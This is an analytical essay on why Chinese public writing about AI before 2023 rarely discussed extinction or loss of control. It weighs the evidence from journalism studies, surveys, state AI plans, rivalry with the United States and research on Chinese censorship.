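Ji, Kuai and Zamith (2024), in *Scrutinizing Algorithms*, studied how Chinese journalists investigated AI, using 23 articles published on WeChat between January 2019 and May 2023. They searched for the Chinese words for "algorithm" and "AI", which produced more than 45,000 results, and picked 11 investigations from the first 30 pages. They found the other 12 through the accounts that had published those 11. They excluded press releases, official statements, translations and ordinary news reports. Nine of the articles are from 2023, and the other 14, including the one in *Renwu*, are from 2019–2022.

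Nearly all the articles were critical. Journalists objected that algorithms brought mechanical logic into matters such as dating, reduced people to data and left them with less control over their own lives. They were writing about dating apps and work schedules, though some of their language, such as algorithms "taking control" of work or "ruling" parts of life, resembles warnings about advanced AI.

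The journalists relied mostly on interviews and public documents. Only one article clearly tried to test an algorithm. Its reporters ordered cars from the ride-hailing company Didi on different phones, and in five of 12 tests the estimated price was higher on an iPhone than on an Android phone. The difference was often no more than 0.5 yuan, so the result is weak evidence of deliberate discrimination. Most of the Meituan and Ele.me engineers contacted for the *Renwu* article refused to talk, citing company confidentiality.

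The articles barely examined how the government itself used AI. They tended to present the state as protecting the public from private platforms, and some described new regulations as a powerful solution without discussing how officials had drawn them up or what harm they might do. One praised the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms for letting users switch off personalised content. Ji and colleagues conclude that journalists acted as watchdogs towards companies and as "loyal facilitators" for the state, largely because of restrictions on the press.

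The sample cannot show how common critical reporting was, because the researchers chose prominent investigations rather than counting all coverage. Censors may also have deleted investigations of police cameras, which the sample would then lack. But the absence of such investigations from the sample fits the disputes over Megvii, the safari park and the riders, in which critics mostly blamed a company, a university or a zoo.

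One of the researchers wrote in Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* that Chinese investigations also dealt more with everyday life, while American ones concentrated on discrimination. The American example was ProPublica's investigation of software that predicted who would commit crimes and was biased against Black people. The software was used in criminal justice, the kind of public use that the Chinese articles avoided.

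### Distrust of companies

Journalists who criticised companies could expect a sympathetic audience. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, surveyed internet users in China, the United States, Britain and Germany in August and September 2019. Among the 6,099 who had heard of facial recognition, Chinese respondents were the most favourable, with 67% accepting it in general, compared with 48% of Americans. Their answers changed sharply when the question named who would run it:

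| Share who accept facial recognition run by | China | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 17% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Central government | 60% | 35% | 47% | 37% |
| Public–private partnerships | 53% | 48% | 51% | 58% |

The gap between acceptance of government and acceptance of companies was widest in China, at 43 percentage points, compared with 27 in Britain, 22 in Germany and five in the United States. Germans accepted companies even less than people in China did.

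Some Chinese respondents may have exaggerated their support for the government because they feared reprisals, as Kostka and colleagues acknowledge. Fear is less likely to explain the low figure for companies, because the state was still promoting the industry in 2019. The crackdown on technology companies began a year later, so it cannot explain the figure either. The researchers recruited people through apps and offered small rewards, which probably attracted respondents who liked technology and so raised acceptance. However, the survey overlapped with the dispute over Megvii, which may have lowered acceptance.

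The survey suggests that the public distrusted companies before official criticism of them grew, which made it easier for journalists and the leadership to find a common target. It does not show that people had formed their trust in the government independently of state media, which had repeatedly presented facial recognition as a tool for catching corrupt local officials.

### What journalists could investigate

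The *Renwu* team could interview riders, look up accident figures, compare old deadlines with new ones and ask two companies for explanations. Guo could sue because he had paid for a pass. A journalist investigating existential risk would have found no victims, no company that had caused such harm and nobody with grounds to sue, because superintelligence did not exist. Journalists in any country would have faced the same difficulty, so a lack of investigations into existential risk is poor evidence of censorship.

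This explanation works less well for essays, which can discuss a danger before it has harmed anyone. The translation of Tim Urban's essay on superintelligence had spread widely on WeChat in 2015 without any accident to report. Journalists could also have kept the blame on private firms by criticising them for trying to build AI that nobody could control, but Ji and colleagues do not report any such criticism. The freedom to criticise companies was therefore not enough to make existential risk a subject for investigative journalism, perhaps because few journalists thought the danger was close.

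There is also little sign that these investigations took attention away from extinction risk. According to Sixth Tone, the *Renwu* reporter wanted to explain why so many riders had accidents and only later discovered the role of the algorithms. Without that discovery, she would probably have written about road safety rather than superintelligence.

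## The race with the United States and the state's development goals

People who worry about jobs or privacy are concerned with what AI will do to them, whereas rivalry with the United States gives a country a reason to build AI faster and makes delay seem dangerous. The rivalry also fits one proposed explanation for why existential risk was rarely discussed, which is that the state wanted growth and national strength from AI and other people took up its themes. The most important document for both the rivalry and the state's goals is the plan that the State Council released in July 2017.

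### What the 2017 plan asked for

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan sets out what the leadership wanted from AI up to 2030. Its first argument for action is that AI has become "a new focus of international competition", in DigiChina's translation. According to the plan, other developed countries were using AI to strengthen their economies and protect their security, so China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative".

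The July plan compares China with developed countries in general and does not mention the United States. According to the plan, China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents but lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The American news site Axios (2017) described China's goal as catching up with the United States in AI research by 2020, whereas the plan refers only to keeping pace with "globally advanced levels".

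The economic targets are precise, while those for laws and ethics are vague:

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | International position | Laws and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | In step with advanced levels | First norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | World-leading in some technologies | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
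| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | World's primary AI innovation centre | More comprehensive laws and norms |

To meet these targets, the core industry would have to grow by about 21% a year between 2020 and 2030. Officials can check whether an industry has reached 400 billion yuan much more easily than whether the country can control the security of AI. The plan also provides for annual progress assessments, which give officials a reason to focus on goals their superiors can measure.

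Much of the plan concerns problems inside China. It proposes using AI to care for an ageing population, reduce pollution, run courts, manage traffic, and detect psychological changes in groups of people early enough to maintain social stability. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written by the plan's translators, argued that China was focused on its own enormous social challenges and that it would be a mistake to see the plan simply as a ploy for world domination. It also warned that the drafters had included some phrases only to satisfy different parts of the bureaucracy. A single phrase about rivalry or safety is therefore weak evidence of what the leaders cared about.

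The plan repeatedly calls for AI to be "controllable", but its section on supervision begins with national security and the protection of secrets, then covers data abuse and systems that are complex, uncertain or hard to interpret. Two other passages come closer to discussing loss of control. In one, the State Council calls for research on combined human and machine intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The other lists "robot alienation" among the major problems that countries share. The plan does not define this phrase, which could refer to robots turning against people or to people becoming estranged from their work and each other. It also does not discuss how humans would control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

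The State Council also planned how the public would learn about AI. Schools were to offer AI courses and gradually introduce programming, companies and laboratories were to open facilities to visitors, and scientists were to help popularise the subject. In a short section on opinion guidance, the State Council told officials to use old and new media to spread news of progress quickly, so that the healthy development of AI would become "a consensus in all of society". It also asked them to respond better to the social, theoretical and legal challenges that AI might bring. Editors who followed this guidance would report achievements promptly and treat problems as matters for officials to resolve, though the section contained no order to suppress a particular worry.

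### AlphaGo and the American restrictions

More than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, according to the Asia Society, which describes an AI "fever" that began overnight. Most Americans barely noticed the match. Go is an ancient Chinese game, and the winning program belonged to an American company. In May 2017, AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion. Axios reported that Beijing blocked live coverage of that match.

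Commentators called the AlphaGo matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science in the late 1950s. According to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, two professors who advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that the matches had spurred politicians to invest in AI.

AlphaGo probably added urgency to a policy already under way. In May 2016, two months after Lee's defeat, the government issued a three-year AI plan intended to create "new momentum for economic development". According to CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, the plan was part of a campaign that the State Council had launched in 2015 to spread the internet through the economy. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) adds that China's technology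 giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. Ke Jie lost only weeks before the State Council completed its 2017 plan, so his defeat can hardly have been the plan's origin.

AlphaGo's matches had also led newspapers to ask whether machines would defeat human intelligence. The matches therefore supported both the view that China was behind the United States and the view that humans were falling behind machines. The government had a familiar response to the first problem, funding laboratories and companies, but no such response to the second.

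American trade policy later strengthened the sense of a contest. A trade war began in 2018, and in 2019 the United States barred its companies from selling parts to the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei. openDemocracy's 2026 essay *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism* describes Huawei as a symbol of national resistance. It connects the episode with memories of the Opium Wars, when foreign powers plundered a China that had been slow to industrialise, and with a saying that Chinese schoolchildren learn, "Backwardness brings on beatings by others." The essay appeared after Huawei had recovered, so it is weak evidence of how people felt in 2019. But it suggests why some people might have heard a call to slow down AI as a call to repeat an old mistake.

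In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies need to train large AI models. Singer and Sheehan write that the controls seemed at the time to threaten the existence of Chinese AI development, although stockpiled and redesigned chips later softened the effect. The controls came near the end of the 2014–2022 period, less than two months before ChatGPT appeared, so they can explain very little of what people wrote during it.

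The chip restrictions may have influenced later writing more. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, discusses an article from after ChatGPT's launch in which Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong argued that leadership in AI helped the United States maintain its dominance. Arcesati says such pessimism had become more common since the restrictions. Huang and Yao also worried about manipulation of public opinion, leaks of government and personal data, military uses, crime and mass unemployment, but did not list extinction or uncontrollable machines among their worries. The article therefore fits the common claim about Chinese discussion before 2023 quite well, although it appeared later.

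*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Jinghan Zeng, 2025) found considerable admiration for American leadership among Chinese specialists, and more interest in catching up with the United States than in overtaking it. (Jinghan Zeng is a political scientist, not the Zeng Yi who ran the 2021 survey.) This attitude could discourage talk of extreme risk, because people who think their country is years behind may expect the leading country to meet the dangers first.

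### Pride, hope and fear on CGTN

State broadcasts combined the race with the other themes. *On the use of pride, hope and fear* (Van Noort, 2022) covers 50 videos about AI from CGTN's English-language YouTube channel. They were the first results when Van Noort searched the channel for "Artificial Intelligence" on 11 March 2021, using a public computer and a new email account. They date from 2016 to March 2021 and range from short clips to long talk shows. Van Noort looked for signs of emotion in the words and images of each video and asked what purpose the emotion served. She found a clear pattern after 30 videos, and the other 20 confirmed it.

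The videos were hopeful about China catching up with the United States. Presenters asked whether China could surpass it, but the videos did not describe the competition as a race that only one side could win. One Chinese academic said that no country could ever monopolise AI.

Speakers expressed pride in achievements ranging from coffee-making robots to AI that helped preserve a dying language. One video reported that 32% of Chinese businesses used AI, compared with 22% in the United States. Another put China's share of global AI patent applications in 2018 at 37%, compared with 25% for the United States. Many of the speakers were company heads or engineers, who had an obvious interest in sharing good news.

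The videos often portrayed Americans as afraid. In a 2019 talk show about why the United States was "anxious" about China's rise in AI, the host asked a guest whether the United States was suddenly losing confidence in itself. Other videos dismissed the idea that China was a threat.

Van Noort found that when the videos discussed the risks of AI itself, they concentrated on job loss and data privacy. They presented both optimistic and pessimistic views of employment. They acknowledged people's privacy concerns but stressed that facial recognition could find missing people and catch criminals. Some also mentioned deepfakes, military uses and a division of society into winners and losers.

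Larger fears also came up, though sometimes only to introduce another subject. A presenter in 2018 quoted Hawking's prediction about powerful AI. In 2019 an AI entrepreneur said some people believed AI would "get out of control", then explained this as the old belief that new technology would destroy all the jobs. In his debate with Jack Ma, Elon Musk predicted that AI would eventually write its own software. Machines that improve themselves are central to many arguments about superintelligence, but Musk was answering Ma's assurance that there would still be jobs.

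Van Noort interpreted emotions and did not measure how prominent each risk was or report how many videos mentioned it. YouTube's ranking determined which 50 videos she saw. Because her sample contained only videos, it could not include the 2017 article in which CGTN asked whether AI would lead to human extinction.

The videos were also aimed mainly at foreigners. They were in English and on YouTube, which is blocked in mainland China. Van Noort thinks the intended viewers were people in Europe and the United States, and perhaps highly educated Chinese living abroad whom China wanted to attract home. Her study is therefore poor evidence of what people in China heard, but it may help explain where the common claim came from. A foreigner who followed Chinese discussion through CGTN would have heard mostly about jobs, privacy and competition with the United States.

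### How priorities could shape discussion without a ban

The State Council's plan quickly led to others. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020, partly to speed up advanced manufacturing, according to DigiChina's *Translation*. In April 2018 the education ministry told provincial education departments and universities to carry out the national plan. In its notice, the ministry called AI a new engine of economic development and told universities to aim for the frontiers of world science. Provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies. Singer and Sheehan describe them as competing to become national AI hubs.

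Rivalry with the United States helped the central government rally support for its AI goals. Jinghan Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the government presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. An official in an inland province might give little attention to another industrial policy, but would find it harder to neglect a matter of national security.

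Local governments announced research parks, and companies announced products to attract customers and investors. Chinese start-ups received 11% of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups in 2016 and 48% in 2017, more than American start-ups received that year. State media also published promotional reports. Two days after the 2017 plan's release, Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) opened with a vice minister of science and technology calling the plan a major step towards making China a global leader.

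Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, drew on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang and found that business and state language converged. This may be why WeChat and People's Daily Online sounded so similar in the study by Zeng and colleagues. Companies and officials both benefited from optimism about AI, so they needed no instructions from each other to sound alike.

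Career incentives may have influenced which risks scholars wrote about. According to Creemers, experts close to the Chinese state very often write about a new technology by explaining its features, diagnosing its benefits and risks, and recommending what the authorities should do. A scholar who writes for officials like this has good reason to choose a risk they can regulate soon. Officials could set rules for facial recognition, but in 2018 it was much less clear what they should do about a superintelligence that might arrive in 2050. This explanation is an inference from how the system works. Direct evidence would have to come from interviews with scholars about why they chose their subjects, or from records of which research proposals received money.

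Official priorities could even lower the share of texts about existential risk without changing any author's choice of subject. Suppose companies and government bodies write a proportion w of all articles about AI, and a proportion a of their articles mention existential risk. Everyone else mentions it in a proportion b of theirs. The overall share is then:

share = w × a + (1 − w) × b

If 0.1% of articles by companies and government bodies discuss the subject, compared with 2% of articles by other authors, and the two groups write equally often, the overall share is 1.05%. If companies and government bodies come to write 80% of the articles, the share falls to 0.48%, even though every author is as interested in the subject as before. Career incentives would instead lower the 2% figure. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by comparing the same kinds of authors before and after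 July 2017. Mao and Shi-Kupfer recorded who wrote each text in their sample but published no yearly figures for each group.

### Where the explanation fits, and where it does not

There is much better evidence that Chinese public talk about AI emphasized growth than that it emphasized rivalry with the United States. Zeng and colleagues found that articles on WeChat and People's Daily Online dealt mainly with economic promise. Zhihu users hardly mentioned military uses of AI when discussing its ethics, and national security was a minor subject in the journals that Junhua Zhu reviewed. Searching for "ethics" misses much writing about geopolitics, but the large study by Zeng and colleagues did not depend on that word. Rivalry with the United States was prominent in CGTN's broadcasts and helped to justify state plans, but there is little sign that it displaced other subjects in everyday writing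 about AI.

The timing gives the explanation some support. Huang Yu found that coverage of factory robots became more positive after the 2017 plan, and science-fiction fears were especially common on Zhihu before 2018. But Chinese AI start-ups also attracted far more money in 2017, and the plan came out only in the second half of July. Business news about AI would probably have grown that year even without the plan.

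If the pursuit of growth had been the main obstacle to discussing extreme risks, officials should have discussed them much more from 2020 to 2022, when the government was willing to sacrifice some growth. Singer and Sheehan call this period the "Crackdown Era". Regulators stopped the share offering of the payments company Ant, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked the private tutoring industry. Many in the party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, and that strict rules would do little harm to the technology.

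A few scientists began to speak publicly about very advanced AI around 2020, and in 2021 the science ministry's experts called for AI to remain under human control. But the two main AI regulations of the period dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which threatened the party's control over information. The leadership's desire for control led to little public concern about AI escaping human control.

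One likely reason loss of control got little attention is that it seemed implausible or far off to officials. Singer and Sheehan write that after 2017 the leaders understood AI mainly through particular applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. Someone who thinks of AI this way has many reasons to regulate it but little reason to fear losing control of it. On this account, the government's economic aims would have mattered less in keeping the risk out of discussion.

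### Official talk of control before ChatGPT

Officials and their advisers used the language of control before 2023. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured the Standing Committee of China's national legislature on AI. He told the legislators that people were divided into an "angel camp" and a "devil camp" (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). The devil camp believed AI was more dangerous to humans than nuclear weapons and might start a third world war. Tan also described a British and American report on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI.

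Tan's own list of social problems included "loss of control over security", along with the loss of legal precision, moral standards, ethical order and privacy. All five are phrased the same way, so he may have chosen the words partly for their rhythm. He told China's legislators that general AI was still at its starting stage and that existing systems had intelligence but not wisdom. The legislators had thus heard that some people considered AI a threat to humanity, but Tan gave them little reason to expect such a threat soon.

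In June 2019 the science ministry's expert committee made "secure and controllable" one of eight governance principles for AI. The first principle called for harmony between humans and machines, and others included fairness, respect for privacy and shared responsibility. The committee said it wanted to coordinate the development of AI with its governance. It had invited public suggestions online before settling on the text.

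"Controllable" was as ambiguous here as in the leaders' speeches. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments from July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati writes that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A company could make its AI more "controllable" by replacing American chips with Chinese ones, but this would not stop the system from acting against its users' interests. These documents show that control was an acceptable subject, though not that officials were worried about superintelligence. The development-priorities explanation therefore does not require a ban on discussing control.

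### What changed after 2022

Chinese officials began to speak much more directly about uncontrollable AI after ChatGPT. MIRI, an American group that campaigns against developing superintelligence, collected their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), for which it was looking for encouraging examples. MIRI says China has signalled a willingness to cooperate since at least 2017, but the only evidence it cites from before 2023 is the State Council's plan.

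In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world must prevent AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He wanted people to remain able to press a stop button at critical moments. Zeng Yi also warned the Council that AI might cause human extinction in the short or the long term. *Global Times*, a party-run newspaper, published his speech. In November China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which about thirty countries agreed to work together on AI risks.

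By 2026 the subject had reached party media and the top of the party. In February China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpted an interview with Zeng Yi about superintelligence by Peng Fei, a commentator at *People's Daily*. Zeng said that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, and that humanity must not let AI development become an arms race. He thought it better to slow down than to risk an irreversible disaster. In July Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" at a conference in Shanghai. Arcesati believes this was the first time he had publicly mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but cautions that he may not have meant the failures that foreign safety researchers fear.

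This sequence fits poorly with a simple version of the development-priorities explanation. If a strong desire for growth kept extreme risks out of official speech, officials should have said less about those risks in 2023, because the government put more emphasis on growth after ChatGPT. Singer and Sheehan describe how regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI that year, partly because Chinese companies needed to catch up with American ones.

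The audience may be part of the explanation, since Zhang spoke at the United Nations and China signed the declaration at a summit in Britain. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the same DigiChina forum that China could not credibly lead global AI governance without engaging with other countries' concerns. She adds that Chinese decision-makers had treated the safety of large general-purpose models as a distant, low-priority concern while Chinese models lagged behind. That would explain why Xi spoke about the issue in 2026, when Chinese models were close to the best, but it fits Zhang's speech less well, because China was still trying to catch up in July 2023.

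The larger difficulty is that too much changed at once:

| Change | When | Likely effect on public discussion of AI |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | October 2022 | More about rivalry |
| Launch of ChatGPT | November 2022 | More about catching up, and about very capable machines |
| Protests against COVID lockdowns | November–December 2022 | More official caution about public debate |
| Economic slump | 2022–2023 | More about growth and jobs |
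| Two open letters on AI risk, which Zeng Yi signed | March and May 2023 | More about extinction and loss of control |

ChatGPT by itself could have both encouraged and discouraged talk about extinction. It gave people their first experience of a machine that could converse about almost anything, which made strong AI easier to imagine. It also showed that China had fallen behind. In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Jinghan Zeng (2025) writes that the chatbot's success made China anxious about losing the competition with the United States and about threats to the party's ideology and rule. Talk about extinction could therefore have risen after November 2022 without any change in the state's priorities, and a change in those priorities could have made the rise larger or smaller.

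A comparison with another country would help a little. If the share of articles about AI that discuss extinction rose from 1% to 4% in China between 2022 and 2023, and from 2% to 5% in Britain, the equal increase of three percentage points would suggest a common cause, most likely ChatGPT. If the share in China had risen by five points instead, something specific to China might account for the extra two. But the comparison could not show whether that was the chip controls, the slump, the protests or the government's new priorities.

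Zeng Yi was studying the existential risk of strong AI before ChatGPT and was still warning about it in 2026. Over that time, his audience grew from readers of WeChat articles on AI ethics to include the UN Security Council and a *People's Daily* commentator. Party media may have become more willing to ask about superintelligence because official priorities had changed, or because their readers were now using chatbots. A search of *People's Daily* for earlier interviews with Zeng would at least show whether its journalists had asked him about superintelligence before.

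## Whether censorship explains the pattern

The clearest signs that censorship kept extinction and loss of control out of Chinese public discussion would be deleted posts, blocked words such as "superintelligence" and orders to editors. The government keeps its instructions secret, but researchers have found ways to look for all three.

Researchers find deletions by downloading new posts quickly and checking later which have gone. They learn what never appears by submitting their own posts and watching what happens. Some apps store their list of banned words on the user's phone or computer, where a skilled researcher can extract it. Orders to editors become known only when somebody leaks them.

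### What the censors removed

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011. They gathered about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Their software saved posts before the censors could read them, then kept checking whether the posts were still online. About 13% disappeared, mostly within a day.

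The political sensitivity of a topic mattered less than one might expect. Censors removed 24% of the posts on topics that the researchers had rated highly sensitive, but also 16% of those on topics with a low rating. King and colleagues therefore looked at sudden surges in posting. They found 87, traced each one to a real event, and calculated:

censorship magnitude = share of posts removed during the surge − share removed at other times

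Censorship rose by an average of 27 percentage points during surges of discussion about events with "collective action potential". It fell by an average of 1 point during surges about government policies and 4 points during surges about other news. Censors also targeted pornography and criticism of the censors.

An event had collective action potential if it involved a protest or crowd outside the internet, people who had organised such action before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests. What a post said about the event made little difference to whether censors removed it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodine in salt protected against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. Censors removed many posts about the rumour, although it had nothing to do with the state. They often left bitter criticism of officials online.

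This method misses posts that a site stops before publication, so the same researchers, King, Pan and Roberts, ran an experiment in 2013 (*Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, 2014). They opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts about current events. They randomly chose whether an account would support or criticise the government on a given kind of event. Sites were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to censor a post about a collective action event than one about other news. Whether the post supported or criticised the government made almost no difference.

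The experiment also found that two thirds of the sites automatically held back at least some posts for review, probably because of particular keywords. They held 40% of all submissions and never published 63% of those, about a quarter of everything the researchers sent. The software was bad at recognising protests, and if anything it held more posts that praised the government than posts that attacked it. Keyword review could therefore have blocked a post about superintelligence, but it could also have blocked a post on almost any other subject.

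### A post about superintelligence and a post about a strike

Suppose a blogger writes that superintelligence will wipe out humanity and that the government is foolish to fund it. Censors who followed the rule King and colleagues found would leave the post alone, because it involves no crowd, no known organiser and no nationalist cause. They would probably leave it alone even if thousands of people joined in, because the 2014 experiment found that sites did not censor collective events that took place only online.

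If taxi drivers went on strike against driverless cars and another blogger told them to go back to work, censors would probably remove the post because it spread news of the strike, even though it opposed the strike. Warnings about superintelligence would face a similar risk of removal only if people began to protest outside an AI laboratory, or if someone with a record of organising protests took up the cause.

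The rule thus predicts that posts about jobs were censored more than posts about extinction, which is the opposite of what the censorship explanation would require. It would also fit the fact that Sheehan found no record of the Wuhan drivers' protest against Baidu's taxis, if that protest took place.

Censors would also have had to delete nearly all posts on a major theme to make it a minor one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts about AI were about extinction, and censors removed 13% of the other 900, leaving 783. To reduce extinction to 1% of the remaining posts, they would have to delete about 92 of the 100 posts about it. In the 2011 data, censors removed roughly 30% of posts during an average surge about collective action. Authors who lost nearly everything they wrote about one subject would probably have noticed, and some would have complained.

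Not all researchers accept the rule. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Harmonized Histories?* summarises a study of live-streaming apps, which banned words related to criticism of the government as well as to collective action. *Dilemma of Criticism* sets out a rival account, in which the party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. If so, the first blogger's attack on government funding might be at risk of a ban, but a general warning about intelligent machines would not.

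The data are also old. King and colleagues collected the posts in 2011 and ran their experiment in 2013, and censors may have changed their priorities by the time AI became a popular subject.

### The Go match that nobody could show live

The best-known act of censorship involving AI in these years concerned Ke Jie's match against Google's AlphaGo in May 2017. A leaked order barred websites from covering the match by stream, live text commentary or photographs, and required them to withdraw any broadcast they had already announced. International Business Times' *Why did China censor DeepMind AlphaGo's match against 19-year-old world Go champion* quotes the order from China Digital Times, a California-based site that collects such leaks. Mcdonald (2017), in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*, wrote that the reason for the ban was unclear.

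Some of the evidence suggests that the ban on broadcasting the match was aimed at Google, which had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after refusing to keep censoring results. Three Chinese journalists told Quartz that they had received oral orders not to broadcast the match. One of their publications could not mention Google at all, while another could name the company but not write about its products. An editor at a Shanghai streaming company said that the company had already sent staff to the venue in Wuzhen and called them back when the ban arrived on 19 May, four days before the first game.

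According to Mcdonald, Chinese reports of that game were brief, none mentioned Google, and television did not cover it. But Sixth Tone, which publishes in English, named Google, and Fortune (2017) carried a report that local news outlets and social media had covered the match widely.

Officials probably did not black out the games to hide the idea that machines were overtaking humans, because people could still read that the human had lost. Sixth Tone quoted Ke as saying that AlphaGo had played like a human the year before and now played "like a god of Go". *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) describes considerable coverage in the Chinese media before the match. A month before the games, the organisers of the Beijing conference had published a Chinese version of Hawking's warning about extinction.

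Google's involvement does not explain everything either, because Google already owned AlphaGo when it beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Caixin Global's *Kasparov-IBM Rivalry Reboots as Google Eyes Global Go Title* (2017) called that match "daily fodder" for Chinese media, and by Google's count 60 million people in China watched it online. But in 2017 Google was co-hosting an event in China, and the likely loser was Chinese.

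Orders from around the same time suggest two further motives. A leaked order in China Digital Times' *Minitrue* (2017) concerned coverage of a table tennis tournament in Germany at which China had suffered a defeat, so national pride may have been a concern in sport generally. Another, in China Digital Times' *Minitrue* (2016), suspended live broadcasts of film awards in Hong Kong and Taiwan to prevent the "negative influence" of what people might say there. An editor cannot cut an awkward remark from a live stream. Any of these motives fits the Go ban better than a wish to suppress fear of AI.

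### Leaked orders and banned words

Searches in English and Chinese turn up no leaked order from before 2023 against discussing human extinction or loss of control. The order about the Go match comes closest. Sarah Cook analysed the 43 orders that leaked in 2017 for Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2018), and neither extinction nor loss of control is among the topics she lists. Fifteen of the orders concerned health and safety, including pollution and child abuse. Six were about the media and censorship, six about official wrongdoing and five about foreign affairs.

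By 2017, China Digital Times had collected more than 2,700 leaked instructions, according to testimony to the USCC, an American congressional commission on China. A web search can't replace reading the whole archive, and even a full reading would cover only what sources had chosen to pass on. China Digital Times also notes in its *Minitrue* series that the published wording may be inexact, because officials sometimes give the orders orally.

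Leaks also became rarer as leaking became more dangerous. Freedom House counted 341 in 2013 and 2014 together, 81 in 2015, 95 in 2016 and 43 in 2017. Some later orders still leaked, including ones on street vendors, the pandemic and the floods in Henan province (VOA 2021).

A rough calculation shows how much the lack of a leak is worth. If the authorities issued just one order a day in 2017, about 12% of them leaked, and the true figure is probably lower because they are likely to have issued more. Suppose that each order has a 5% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance that none of n orders leaks is then:

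P(no leak) = 0.95ⁿ

The chance that every order stayed secret is 95% for a single order, 36% for 20 orders and about 5% for 60. A few instructions about existential risk could easily have stayed secret, but a long campaign like those officials waged against other subjects probably could not. These figures would be too low if leakers found orders about AI too dull to be worth the danger.

Lists of banned words avoid this problem, because an app that blocks words using a built-in list has to contain the whole list. The Open Technology Fund describes a study in which researchers extracted 19,464 banned terms from three live-streaming apps between February 2015 and October 2016. Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017) reports on more than 180,000 banned terms from over 200 games. Knockel and his colleagues (2017) sorted a random sample of 7,000 of the gaming terms by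 subject. About half were social, such as references to gambling and illicit goods, 15% were political and 5% concerned events.

AI is not among the themes in these summaries, but a small group of terms could have gone unnoticed. If 20 of the 180,000 gaming terms were about dangerous AI, a random sample of 7,000 would contain fewer than one of them on average. The live-streaming lists are public, as is Citizen Lab's collection of 9,054 terms from 13 older lists. Searching them for the Chinese words for "superintelligence" or "human extinction" would be a firmer test. A match for *shikong* would be much weaker evidence, since people also use the word for malfunctions.

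Even if the lists contained no relevant terms, that finding would apply only to those apps. Companies compile their own lists, which overlap little, and some block competitors' names. People chatting in a game or under a live stream are unlikely to discuss superintelligence, so the operators had little reason to ban the word. The lists used by WeChat and Zhihu would matter most here.

### What the records cannot show

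Defenders of the censorship explanation can reply that most studies include only texts that survived. Those texts show that people could publish on existential risk, but not what happened to versions that someone objected to. If censors deleted posts that blamed the Chinese government for endangering humanity and kept philosophical ones, the debate would now look less political than it was. Deleting even a small number of posts could have changed its tone considerably.

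Self-censorship is even harder to rule out. King and colleagues acknowledge that their 2013 study misses it, and they suspect that threats, violence and the silence that results are the most important things they could not observe. Their later paper describes how uncertain companies were about the rules and suggests that officials may find this uncertainty useful, because people stay further from a vague boundary than from a clear one.

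The risks for writers grew in 2017. Freedom House reports that from June news providers needed a licence, from 1 October users had to register their real names to comment online, and a week later people who ran online groups became responsible for policing them. The country had 175 investigative journalists that year, 58% fewer than in 2011.

These changes make it harder to attribute the pattern to official priorities. The science-fiction fears common on Zhihu before 2018 may have declined because the State Council published its AI plan in July 2017, or because users became more careful after a new rule required them to give their real names that October. Yearly counts alone could not separate these explanations. Comparing Zhihu users who already wrote under their real names with those who did not might, since the rule should have affected the second group more.

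To censor themselves, writers would still need some reason to think that superintelligence was risky to discuss. Demanding that China stop developing AI meant opposing a national plan, and accusing the leadership of recklessness was obviously risky. But a writer could ask whether machines might one day replace humanity without doing either, and Zhao Tingyang did so at length while working for a state academy. Self-censorship is therefore a more plausible explanation for the lack of political conclusions than for silence about the danger of superintelligence.

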